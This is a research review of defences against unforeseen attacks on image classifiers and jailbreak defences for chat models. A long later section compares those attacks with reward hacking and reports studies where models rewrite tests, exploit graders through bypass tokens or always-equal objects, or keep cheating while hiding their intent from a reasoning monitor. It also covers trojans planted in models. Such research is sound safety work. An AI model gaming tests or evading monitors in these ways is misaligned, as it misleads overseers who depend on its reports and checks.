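The largest gains on images have come from training against one very broad set of changes, defined by how similar two pictures look rather than how much their pixels differ. Penalising unstable outputs, varying the training images and disturbing a model's internal activations have also helped, but usually less. Some language-model defences carry over to new kinds of attack much better than image defences do.

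### Perceptual adversarial training

Pixel norms are a poor guide to what people notice, because an L-infinity limit large enough to include a barely visible warp would also allow changes that ruin the picture. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) therefore proposed training against all changes a person would not notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an existing measure of how differently a neural network responds to two pictures.

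To compute LPIPS, pass an image through a convolutional network with $L$ layers. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, one for each of the layer's channels. Scale every such list to length one, and call the result for layer $l$ $\hat g_l(x)$. Then divide by the square root of the number of positions, $w_l h_l$, so that big layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long vector:

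$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

In a network with a single layer of four positions and two channels, suppose a change to the image turns the activations at one position from (3, 4) into (4, 3). The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which lie 0.28 apart. Dividing by $\sqrt4$ gives an LPIPS distance of 0.14. If the change had doubled both activations instead, the distance would be zero.

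The training objective is the one from Mądry and colleagues with a different set of allowed changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{d(x',x)\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

The inner search is harder than under a pixel norm because a neural network defines the boundary of the set. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the hard boundary with a penalty, so the search maximises the loss minus $\lambda\max(0,\,d(x',x)-\epsilon)$. The penalty is zero within the limit $\epsilon$ and grows with the distance beyond it. During training they used a faster version of the search that sometimes overshoots the limit. The network that measures distance can be a separate one, such as the older image classifier AlexNet, or it can be the classifier being trained, in which case the distance measure changes during training.

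They checked LPIPS against human judgement by showing people an original picture and an attacked one in quick succession and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average AlexNet-based distance correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference ($r=0.94$). The answers also let them compare the sizes of different kinds of attack, which pixel norms don't. They chose sizes for the five test attacks below that people noticed about equally often.

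The results on ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset of ImageNet, are accuracies in percent. "Spatial" warps the picture, and the fourth row is for a model that trained on one of the five attacks at each step, picked at random:

| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Colour | Union of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
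| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| All five, at random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

The perceptual model was trained on none of the five attacks but still had by far the highest union accuracy. It was slightly worse than the L2 model under three of them. Its whole advantage comes from the spatial and colour attacks, which L2 training protects against poorly.

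On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with AlexNet reached a union accuracy of 27.8% over four attacks. The max strategy, which trained on all four, reached 21.4% and took about four times as long. However, the max strategy was much more accurate on clean images, at 84.0% compared with 71.6%.

The most obvious drawback on ImageNet-100 was again lower clean accuracy, which fell from 89.1% to 72.6%, although L2 training also lowered it, to 75.3%. More seriously, the model remained almost defenceless against a thorough search of the perceptual set. Its accuracy under Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack was 2.4%, still the best of any model they tested on that dataset.

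### Does a broad set work because it contains the narrow ones?

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the common perturbation types as near subsets of the perceptual set. A visible patch on the picture is an exception, since it lies outside that set even if it leaves the true label unchanged. On this reading, training already covered the kind of picture that the five test attacks mostly produce, even though it didn't use those attacks.

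Two of their measurements support this. The five attacks produced images at similar LPIPS distances from the originals, but at enormously different L2 and L-infinity distances, so one moderate perceptual limit can cover all five, while a pixel limit would have to be huge. They also found that the perceptual attack succeeded on nearly every image where an L2 or spatial attack did. This is weaker evidence because it shows which images are fragile rather than which changes the perceptual limit allows. An attack that succeeds on almost every image will overlap with any other attack.

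A better test is to shrink the training set of changes and see which protection disappears. Dai and colleagues (2022) report CIFAR-10 results for perceptual training at two limits. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.5 cut union accuracy from 27.8% to 2.1%. Accuracy under the spatial attack fell from 64.5% to 5.8%, while accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks rose by about ten points each. One would expect this if the smaller set still contained most of the pixel changes but no longer most of the warps.

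Containment can't be the full explanation, however. If one set of changes contains another, a model must be at least as accurate under the smaller set as under the larger. The CIFAR-10 model trained at limit 1 was right only 9.8% of the time under a perceptual attack at limit 0.5, so its accuracy across all the changes allowed in training was at most 9.8%, and containment guarantees no more than that under the narrower attacks. Its measured union accuracy was almost three times as high. The narrow attacks apparently don't find the worst changes in the perceptual set, and the model has learned to handle many of the changes they do find.

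### Variation regularization

Dai and colleagues tried to improve protection beyond the training set without guessing what lies there. Their bound on the loss of protection shrinks when attacks move a model's features less, so they added that movement to the training loss:

$$\min_{f}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\right]$$

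The first term is ordinary adversarial training against the source threat model $S$. The second penalises variation in the features $h$ under that threat model, with strength $\lambda$. In most experiments, $h$ was the network's list of class scores. Suppose two attacked versions of a frog picture are both labelled "frog", but the score for that class is 9 in one and 2 in the other. The ordinary training loss is already fairly low for both, since both labels are right, but the penalty pushes the two scores closer together.

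The table shows accuracies in percent without and with the penalty. The union covers the training attack, larger L-infinity and L2 attacks, a spatial attack and a colour attack. (ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.)

| Data, network and training attack | No attack | Spatial with training attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L2 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
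| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L-infinity | 82.8 → 72.9 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, L-infinity | 85.9 → 72.7 | 2.3 → 25.3 | 1.1 → 14.7 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, L-infinity | 80.6 → 78.0 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, L2 | 60.9 → 51.5 | 1.8 → 5.1 | 0.4 → 3.1 |

Union accuracy rose in every row, and accuracy under the training attack stayed about the same or improved slightly. The model would have looked worse to a developer who tested only clean images and that attack, because clean accuracy fell by up to 13 points. The final accuracies are still low. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by nine points and raised union accuracy by less than three.

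Dai and colleagues suspect that the penalty makes the boundaries between classes smoother, which may stop the model from fitting some images well. The method also requires more computation.

Combining the penalty with perceptual training gave their best results:

| Perceptual limit | Penalty strength | Union of four | Spatial | Colour | L-infinity | L2 | Perceptual attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
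| 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 2.2 | 86.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 86.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 29.7 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 27.8 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 9.8 | 71.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 28.8 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 30.8 | 72.5 |

In the third row, the model trained with the small limit and the stronger penalty had almost the same union accuracy as one trained at twice the limit, and it was 13.5 points more accurate on clean images. The penalty restored most of the spatial protection lost by halving the limit. This counts against the view that only a broad enough training set can protect against warps.

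The result in this row may depend heavily on tuning, because union accuracy jumped from 3.7% to 24.9% between two neighbouring penalty strengths. Some of the gains could also be gradient masking, because they all came under attacks without a gradient-free check. Accuracy fell under L-infinity and L2, which the researchers tested with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that uses no gradients. Gradient masking is less of a worry in the previous table, because AutoAttack also showed gains against larger L-infinity attacks in every case there.

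### Defences without adversarial examples

AugMix never attacks the model during training. It applies random alterations to each training picture and mixes the altered versions together. Kang and colleagues compared it with other such methods in the original version of ImageNet-UA. The columns for the six attack types show UAR, and the last column is their mean:

| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy on clean images | L1 | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | mUAR |
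|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 94.6 | 22.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 93.6 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 95.1 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 23.2 |

Stylized ImageNet renders the training images in other visual styles, so the network relies less on texture. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to small areas of the images. AugMix did better than either and slightly improved accuracy on clean images, whereas adversarial training nearly always lowers it. AugMix also helped against fog, the only held-out attack type against which L2 adversarial training brought no substantial gain. None of the three methods helped against JPEG attacks.

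The best L2-trained model has an mUAR of 50.7, so AugMix recovers only part of the benefit of adversarial training. The comparison is approximate because, for this table, Kang and colleagues used models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and then restricted the models' answers to 100 classes.

More training data helped, though Kang and colleagues note that it helped much less than it does on many other robustness tests. The larger network ResNeXt-101 had an mUAR of 13.4, hardly better than ResNet-50. Training it on another billion or so images raised that to 19.0.

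Laidlaw and colleagues included another non-adversarial defence, manifold regularization by Jin and Rinard, in their CIFAR-10 comparison. Its union accuracy over the four narrow attacks was 21.2%, about the same as max training on all four. Its accuracy on clean images was only 72.1%, so a defence that avoids adversarial examples can still lower clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues let the classifier decline to answer when an input looks suspicious, which improves robustness to unseen perturbation types but means the model gives fewer answers.

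### Latent adversarial training

A warp and a colour shift look very different in pixels, but they may disturb some of the same features inside a network. Latent adversarial training therefore moves the attacker inside. Split a network into early layers $f$ and later layers $g$, so that its output for an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$. The attacker leaves the input alone and changes the activations between the two parts:

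$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}L\left(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\right)$$

Earlier researchers had used latent adversarial training to resist ordinary $L_p$ attacks with less compute. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also helps with failures that developers have no examples of. They reasoned that it may be hard to find an input that triggers a failure, but easier to find the internal state that goes with it. Some of the internal states found this way cannot arise from any real input. Training against them may be wasted effort, but it also lets the method cover failures that a search over inputs would miss.

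In the image experiment, they briefly trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations that latent adversarial training perturbs. They then tested it with 18 ImageNet-UA attacks, leaving out the two $L_p$ attacks in the collection. Each method can trade clean accuracy for robustness, so they compared the best combinations of the two that each method achieved. Latent adversarial training did best at every point along this trade-off. Its improvement in the area under the curve of best combinations was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training. This percentage compares two gains, so it does not show that the models became robust in absolute terms.

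In most runs of ordinary adversarial training, most of the saved models were less accurate under the 18 held-out attacks than the network had been before adversarial training. In the original ImageNet-UA results of Kang and colleagues, by contrast, training on $L_p$ attacks usually improved robustness to unforeseen ones. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, because some of their own runs also improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. The difference may come from how long the networks were trained, since Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network for one pass through the data, while Kang and colleagues trained for 90 passes.

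They also tested trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants through the training data and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. They planted eight trojans in each model, then trained on clean data without the triggers. In the image classifier, latent training again gave a 68% larger improvement than ordinary adversarial training in removing trojans triggered by a small patch, but only a 1.5% larger improvement for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture.

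On text, latent training's advantage was small or inconsistent. For a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, latent training improved the summary measure by 1.1% more than adversarial training on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The test used misleading passages written by people, a kind of attack none of the methods had trained on. Casper and colleagues also planted the same eight trojans in the chat model Llama-2-7b in two experiments that used different training conversations. Latent training removed the trojans better in one and worse in the other.

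With some settings and stopping times, all three methods made the chat model more likely to produce a planted response, although their training data never contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues cite a similar 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues. A robustness method can therefore strengthen a failure absent from its training data, and its developer would find out only by testing for that failure.

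Latent training also needs careful tuning. The results depended on which layer the attacker changed, and the size limit $\epsilon$ has no clear meaning for internal activations. Casper and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion parameters and did not test prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals.

In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version of latent adversarial training, in which the internal changes are chosen to elicit particular harmful behaviours. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that the original method concentrates Llama 2 7B's tendency to refuse into fewer internal directions. The model then held up somewhat better against internal interventions derived from other models, but worse against those derived from itself. They tested one model and one kind of intervention, so the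 result may not be general. It does show that a defence can look better when tested with attacks borrowed from other models while becoming easier to defeat with attacks tailored to the defended model.

### Language-model defences and unseen attack families

Jailbreaks are attempts to get a chat model to answer harmful requests by disguising or reframing them, and new kinds keep appearing. Because progress in image research had been slow, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rapid Response* against aiming for a defence that resists every jailbreak in advance. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears, much as continual robust training does for attacks on image models.

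Peng and colleagues gave their defences one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. In the best of five methods, they fine-tuned a separate classifier on the examples, the imitations and harmless queries, and used it to screen prompts before they reached the chat model. Averaged over three chat models, this cut the success rate of the same six strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of what they call out-of-distribution attacks by 93.6%.

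These figures are impressive for one example per strategy, but the "out-of-distribution" attacks were new variants of strategies the defence had already seen, so the test shows only how far protection spreads within a family of attacks. That spread varied by method. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules for each strategy, cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold after one example, but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the fine-tuned classifier did. Generating more imitations helped the classifier a great deal, which suggests that variety in the training examples matters even when they all come from one original.

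The most direct evidence for protection across attack families comes from *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026). The method leaves a chat model's own parameters unchanged and adjusts its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. It selects a fifth of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor between 0.2 and 5 that depends on the prompt. It simultaneously learns which heads to adjust and how strongly.

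The training set had only 30 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals in the model's own style, and half were ordinary requests paired with its normal answers. Obidov and colleagues tested five models on nine families of harmful prompts, with 235 prompts in each. They also trained versions whose harmful examples all came from one family. The figures are averages over the five models, in percent:

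| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain harmful requests | 96.4 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| 15 jailbreaks written by people | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| 15 jailbreaks from one automated family | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 from each of these three families | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |

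Adding families to the training set brought no clear benefit when the number of examples stayed the same. The model trained on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, rejected almost as many harmful prompts as the one trained on all three families.

The average of 96.4% includes the plain requests used in training. On the other eight families, the rejection rate still rose from 68.8% in the undefended models to 96.1%. The lowest rate for any one model on any one family was 84.7%. None of the image results show transfer this strong from such a narrow training set.

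One likely reason is that every prompt in the test requests help with something harmful, so the right response is always to refuse, and the attack families differ only in how the request is made. The undefended models already refused 90.4% of the plain requests, so the defence had to extend a behaviour they mostly already had. An image classifier, by contrast, has no single response that is right for every attacked picture. Several of the nine families are also closely related, so the test includes fewer independent attack types than that number suggests.

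A model can also achieve a high rejection rate by refusing everything. When Obidov and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to the same 30 examples, the resulting models rejected 96.1% of the harmful prompts, almost exactly as many as AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests. Testing on held-out attacks alone would not have shown that AttentionSwitch was the more useful defence.

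Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, went further and used no jailbreaks in training. Their detector learns how ordinary prompts move through a model's layers and flags prompts that move differently. Across ten kinds of jailbreak on Llama2-7B, it had a mean AUROC of 0.94, meaning it rated a randomly chosen jailbreak as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 94% of the time. At a setting that caught 95% of jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Because the detector was trained without jailbreaks, these results don't depend on how closely the test families resemble training ones. But fixed test sets have overstated how well such defences work against attackers who adapt. AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2% of adapted attacks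 on average, and Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 85% on the model they report.

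## How far do reward exploits resemble image attacks?

Reward exploits resemble image attacks in that a developer can train a model against the known kinds and still has to worry about the others. A language model looks for exploits itself because they earn it reward, which makes the problem harder than it is for image attacks. But a model can resist one exploit without having to fall for another, and it may recognise all exploits as cheating, which would make the problem easier.

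### The correspondence

The main terms line up as follows:

| Image attacks | Reward exploits | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation type, such as warping | Exploit type, such as hardcoding | Both are groups with a shared mechanism, but only perturbation types have exact definitions |
| Size limit $\epsilon$ | No agreed equivalent | Poorly |
| Adversarial training | Penalties on detected exploits | Both train on failures, but only adversarial training searches for the worst ones |
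| Unforeseen attack | Held-out exploit type | Well, if the held-out type is really different |
| Gradient masking | Exploits that a monitor can no longer see | Both make a defence look better than it is |

The definitions come from the two fields, but the pairings are inferred from them, and no work discussed here sets out the full set. The pairing of adversarial training with penalties has the most direct support: *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a grader and another to catch it. Support for the last row comes from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, as recounted in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). They added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training reward, and under strong optimisation the model kept cheating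 but stopped revealing its intent.

Penalties and adversarial training look less alike once one writes them down. Training with a penalty seeks parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,a)-\lambda M(x,a)\right]$$

where the model $\pi_\theta$ writes a response $a$ to a prompt $x$, and $R$ is the proxy reward. $M$ is 1 if the monitor flags the response and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike adversarial training, this involves no search for the worst case. The penalty acts only on exploits that the model happens to try and the monitor happens to catch. If a model uses some exploit once in 100,000 responses, a training run of 50,000 responses will contain, on average, half an example of it.

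A closer equivalent of adversarial training would have an agent search for exploits deliberately. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the training report for the model of that name, describes a "hack agent" that did this in the model's training environments. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. The developers continued the search until the agent could find no more.

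Reward exploits may be easier to defend against than image attacks, because a developer can often close a loophole in a grader but can't stop an attacker from warping a picture. But a search that finds no more loopholes doesn't prove that none remain, just as failed attacks on the MNIST model with masked gradients didn't prove that it was robust.

### The model does the searching

Attacks on an image classifier come from someone else, and training always pushes the classifier to resist them. In reinforcement learning, the model that the developer wants to make honest also finds the exploits, and training rewards it for any exploit the monitor misses. A run that penalises hardcoding and test overwriting will therefore reinforce a third, undetected exploit if the model happens to find one.

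How strongly it does so depends on how well the model is doing honestly. A common training algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model write several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The larger $A_i$ is, the more training raises the probability of that response. Suppose one response in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 with an exploit that the monitor misses. If the other seven fail and get 0, the exploit's $A_i$ is 2.65. If five of the other seven solve the task and also earn 1, it is 0.58. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most on tasks the model can't yet do.

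*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. At first, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed, because they wrote checks that their own solutions could not pass. After about ten steps, they went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps, they began rewriting the tests again, now replacing the checks with print statements that always succeeded. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds.

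When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, though the weaker Llama model did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. The experiment shows that a fall in cheating can be temporary, and that too little reward for honest solutions helps to bring it back. The second wave of cheating used a new method within the same exploit type, so the experiment is not evidence that models move between types.

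Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closer to the question of types. They trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests that allowed three exploits. A model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program before the tests could fail it, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The pass rate on these flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. When the researchers blocked some of the exploits, the models switched to those that still earned reward. In another experiment, the researchers switched to a correct reward partway through training. Open cheating subsided, but when asked directly, the model could still explain how to fool the tests, and cheating returned quickly once the researchers restored the flawed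 reward.

Nothing like this happens in image training, where defending against one type of perturbation does not make another more rewarding for the classifier. In this respect, the image results probably give too optimistic a picture of reward exploits. Thaman also links exploitation to reward training, and found much higher exploit rates in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in a sibling model on the same tasks. That comparison shows only an association, because sibling models can differ in other ways too.

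Union accuracy matters so much for a deployed image classifier because an opponent keeps searching for its weakest point. With reward exploits, the model itself does the searching, so a language model that has really lost the tendency to exploit faces no such opponent. For such a model, the average rate of exploitation on ordinary tasks may be a fair measure of the risk, at least until further training rewards exploits again.

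### Exploits have no agreed size

Anyone can check whether a changed image lies within an L-infinity limit of 8, but no such check exists for exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 recorded exploits in 331 environments, sorts them into categories it calls coarse, and one record can belong to several. Some categories describe a mechanism, such as manipulating timers or counters. Another, "deceptive-rationalization", covers cases in which the agent presents its exploit as legitimate, which it could do with any mechanism. The largest category, "hollow-implementation", contains 2,243 of the records.

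Dai and colleagues formally define an unforeseen attack by comparing the attacker's set of changes with the trainer's. This definition does not carry over to reward exploits, because a developer cannot write down the set of all exploits of a grader. A developer who could do so would presumably fix the grader.

It is also hard to decide when two exploits are different. The research group EleutherAI built a testbed, djinn, with 26 exploit types, each paired with a grader vulnerable to it. In one experiment, a grader used for training skipped all tests when a comment in the code contained a magic token, such as ALLOW_INSECURE_PASS. A grader used for testing skipped all tests when it found the string BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK, which the model could also put in a comment. These count as separate types, but a model that has learned one has practically learned the other. EleutherAI cautions that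 its training and test exploits were closely aligned in style, format and genre. L1 and L-infinity image attacks can't turn out to be near-duplicates in this way, because their definitions show how far they overlap.

Some exploits are also hard to tell from honest mistakes. EleutherAI set aside two of the ten types it tested in that experiment, hardcoding and resource exhaustion, because they often arose from poor code rather than an attempt to cheat. Image attacks don't have this ambiguity, because the right label for a picture of a swan is still "swan" however the attacker changes the pixels.

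Without a size limit, it is also hard to compare exploits by difficulty. If a model never uses a held-out exploit, the countermeasure may have worked, or the exploit may be too hard for that model to find. The lack of a scale therefore makes encouraging results easier to get by accident, though it doesn't make real protection less likely.

### Nothing forces a trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can resist both attacks in their toy task. None of the works discussed here proves a similar result for reward exploits.

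There is reason to doubt that such a proof exists for exploits in general, because a model can always avoid all of them by doing the task as intended or, if it can't, saying so. Refusing to hardcode the answers, for example, never forces it to overwrite the tests. In Vaid's experiments, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, a rule against cheating, and permission to stop and report the problem. Even when agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Reporting it would have been the right response no matter which ways of cheating were available.

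So there is a policy that resists every exploit, but training may not find it because the reward can favour cheating. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of problems honestly, gets a reward of 1 for each problem that passes, and can use three exploits that always work. Penalties make the first two worthless, but the third still gets a reward of 1, while honest work averages 0.2, so training favours the exploit. If the model could solve 95% of the problems honestly, the advantage of cheating would shrink to 0.05, and even a monitor that caught the third exploit only occasionally could remove that advantage.

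Reward exploits create a conflict between honesty and the flawed reward, whereas Tramèr and Boneh describe a conflict between two kinds of robustness. Theirs depends on the data and the attacks, so no improvement in the classifier removes it. Language models are in a better position, because the conflict they face weakens as the model gets better at the task or the grader improves.

### Is cheating a single concept to the model?

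Different types of image attack have little in common as inputs to a classifier. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a great deal of text about cheating and can identify both deleting a failing test and copying an answer key as examples of it. If the model relies on that general concept when it chooses exploits, training against a few of them could weaken them all.

Wu and Tang looked for such an idea inside their two models. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters other than programming. The sentences in each pair were as alike as possible, except that one involved an illegitimate shortcut. They then computed

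$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+-h_i^-\right)$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the model's internal activations for the shortcut sentence and its partner in pair $i$. The result $d$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the projection of any other activation onto it gives a "shortcut" score. They used 60 pairs to compute the direction and the other 20 to check it.

During training on code, the score on the shortcut direction rose along with the rate of cheating. The score separated cheating attempts from the rest with an AUC of 97.0 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Directions for verbosity, formality and code style, which should be unrelated to cheating, reached only 51 to 57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely than the shortcut direction did.

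Surprisingly, sentences about ordinary life can be used to build a detector for cheating on programming tests. But the only exploit in the experiment was rewriting the tests, so the result connects one exploit type to a general idea of shortcuts and doesn't show that other types connect to it. Both models were also small, with three and four billion parameters.

Other detectors provide less evidence of a shared concept, even when they are more accurate. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a monitor on the internal states of a coding model and reached a mean AUC of 0.997 on new problems. But these problems involved the same kinds of shortcut as the training problems, so a monitor could score well by recognising familiar tricks. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts in the test data involved editing them.

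A model may also exploit a grader without any thought of cheating. While fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on exploits, EleutherAI searched its written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits at an early checkpoint, but in only 16.7% of 192 later in training. To EleutherAI, the early exploits looked accidental and only the later ones deliberate. The word search is a rough guide, because a model may not name what it is doing. But if many early exploits really are accidents, a countermeasure aimed at the intention to cheat will miss them, and training may reward them until they become deliberate.

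The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests how a general habit might develop from such beginnings. It argues that when padding an answer earns more than improving it, the model learns a "baseline meta-strategy" of working on whatever the grader can see. This is a plausible explanation of why exploits might be related, but it needs evidence that learning some exploits makes a model use others.

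### Does exploitation spread from one type to another?

The most direct evidence comes from an earlier djinn experiment. EleutherAI used about 750 programming problems, with a separate flawed grader for each exploit type and a secure grader for comparison. It fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on the 13 held-out types. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

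When EleutherAI asked the fine-tuned models to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

The two models were therefore about equally able to exploit the new graders, but GPT-OSS 20B was much more inclined to. It used exploits unasked about 70% as often as when asked, compared with less than 15% for Qwen 3 32B. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. There were a few exceptions, such as replacing the grader's functions with fake ones, which both models managed only after fine-tuning. Exploitation can spread to types absent from training, but how far depends on the model. A single concept of cheating might influence GPT-OSS's behavior but not Qwen's.

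The hints make 25% a poor guide to how often a model would exploit graders in practice, where it would get no hints. Some of the successes may also have been genuine attempts at the task that were wrong but passed a weak grader. EleutherAI found such cases among the apparent exploits in its reinforcement learning runs.

Similar reports go back to 2024, when researchers rewarded GPT-3.5 Turbo for gaming several sets of multiple-choice tasks and found that it then gamed other sets more often. It also reasoned more about how someone would evaluate its answers, a habit that could carry over from one exploit to another.

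School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks published by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, extended the study of reward exploits beyond code. Each task states a flawed way of grading the answer. A thank-you note, for example, might be graded by how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. According to Thaman's summary, training models on these low-stakes exploits led them to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

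Transfer in the opposite direction, from code to such tasks, looks weaker. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning in programming environments with loopholes. The model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the task, so that only a cheat can pass. On School of Reward Hacks, the rate rose only slightly. The model already cheated often on those tasks before training, which left less room for an increase, but the contrast still suggests that cheating learned in code does not spread evenly to other tasks.

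Other results also suggest that gaming learned in one setting can spread to another. Khalifa and colleagues found more exploits on ordinary programming problems after training in their arithmetic environment, even though the mechanisms differed. In the Adversarial Reward Auditing experiments, training on code gaming also made a model more sycophantic.

Vaid tested whether cheating carries over to a new task without any training. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked on one problem with either a teammate's accepted cheat or an empty record in view, then on a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. In larger networks, cheating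 spread from agent to agent on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

Every problem in Vaid's experiments invited the same type of exploit, so the experiments show that cheating carries over to new tasks but don't test whether it carries over to new types of exploit. Agents often said they copied the cheat because a label showed that the system had accepted it, so the label may have worked as permission. Some of what looks like a general disposition to cheat may therefore be a response to signs that cheating is allowed in that setting.

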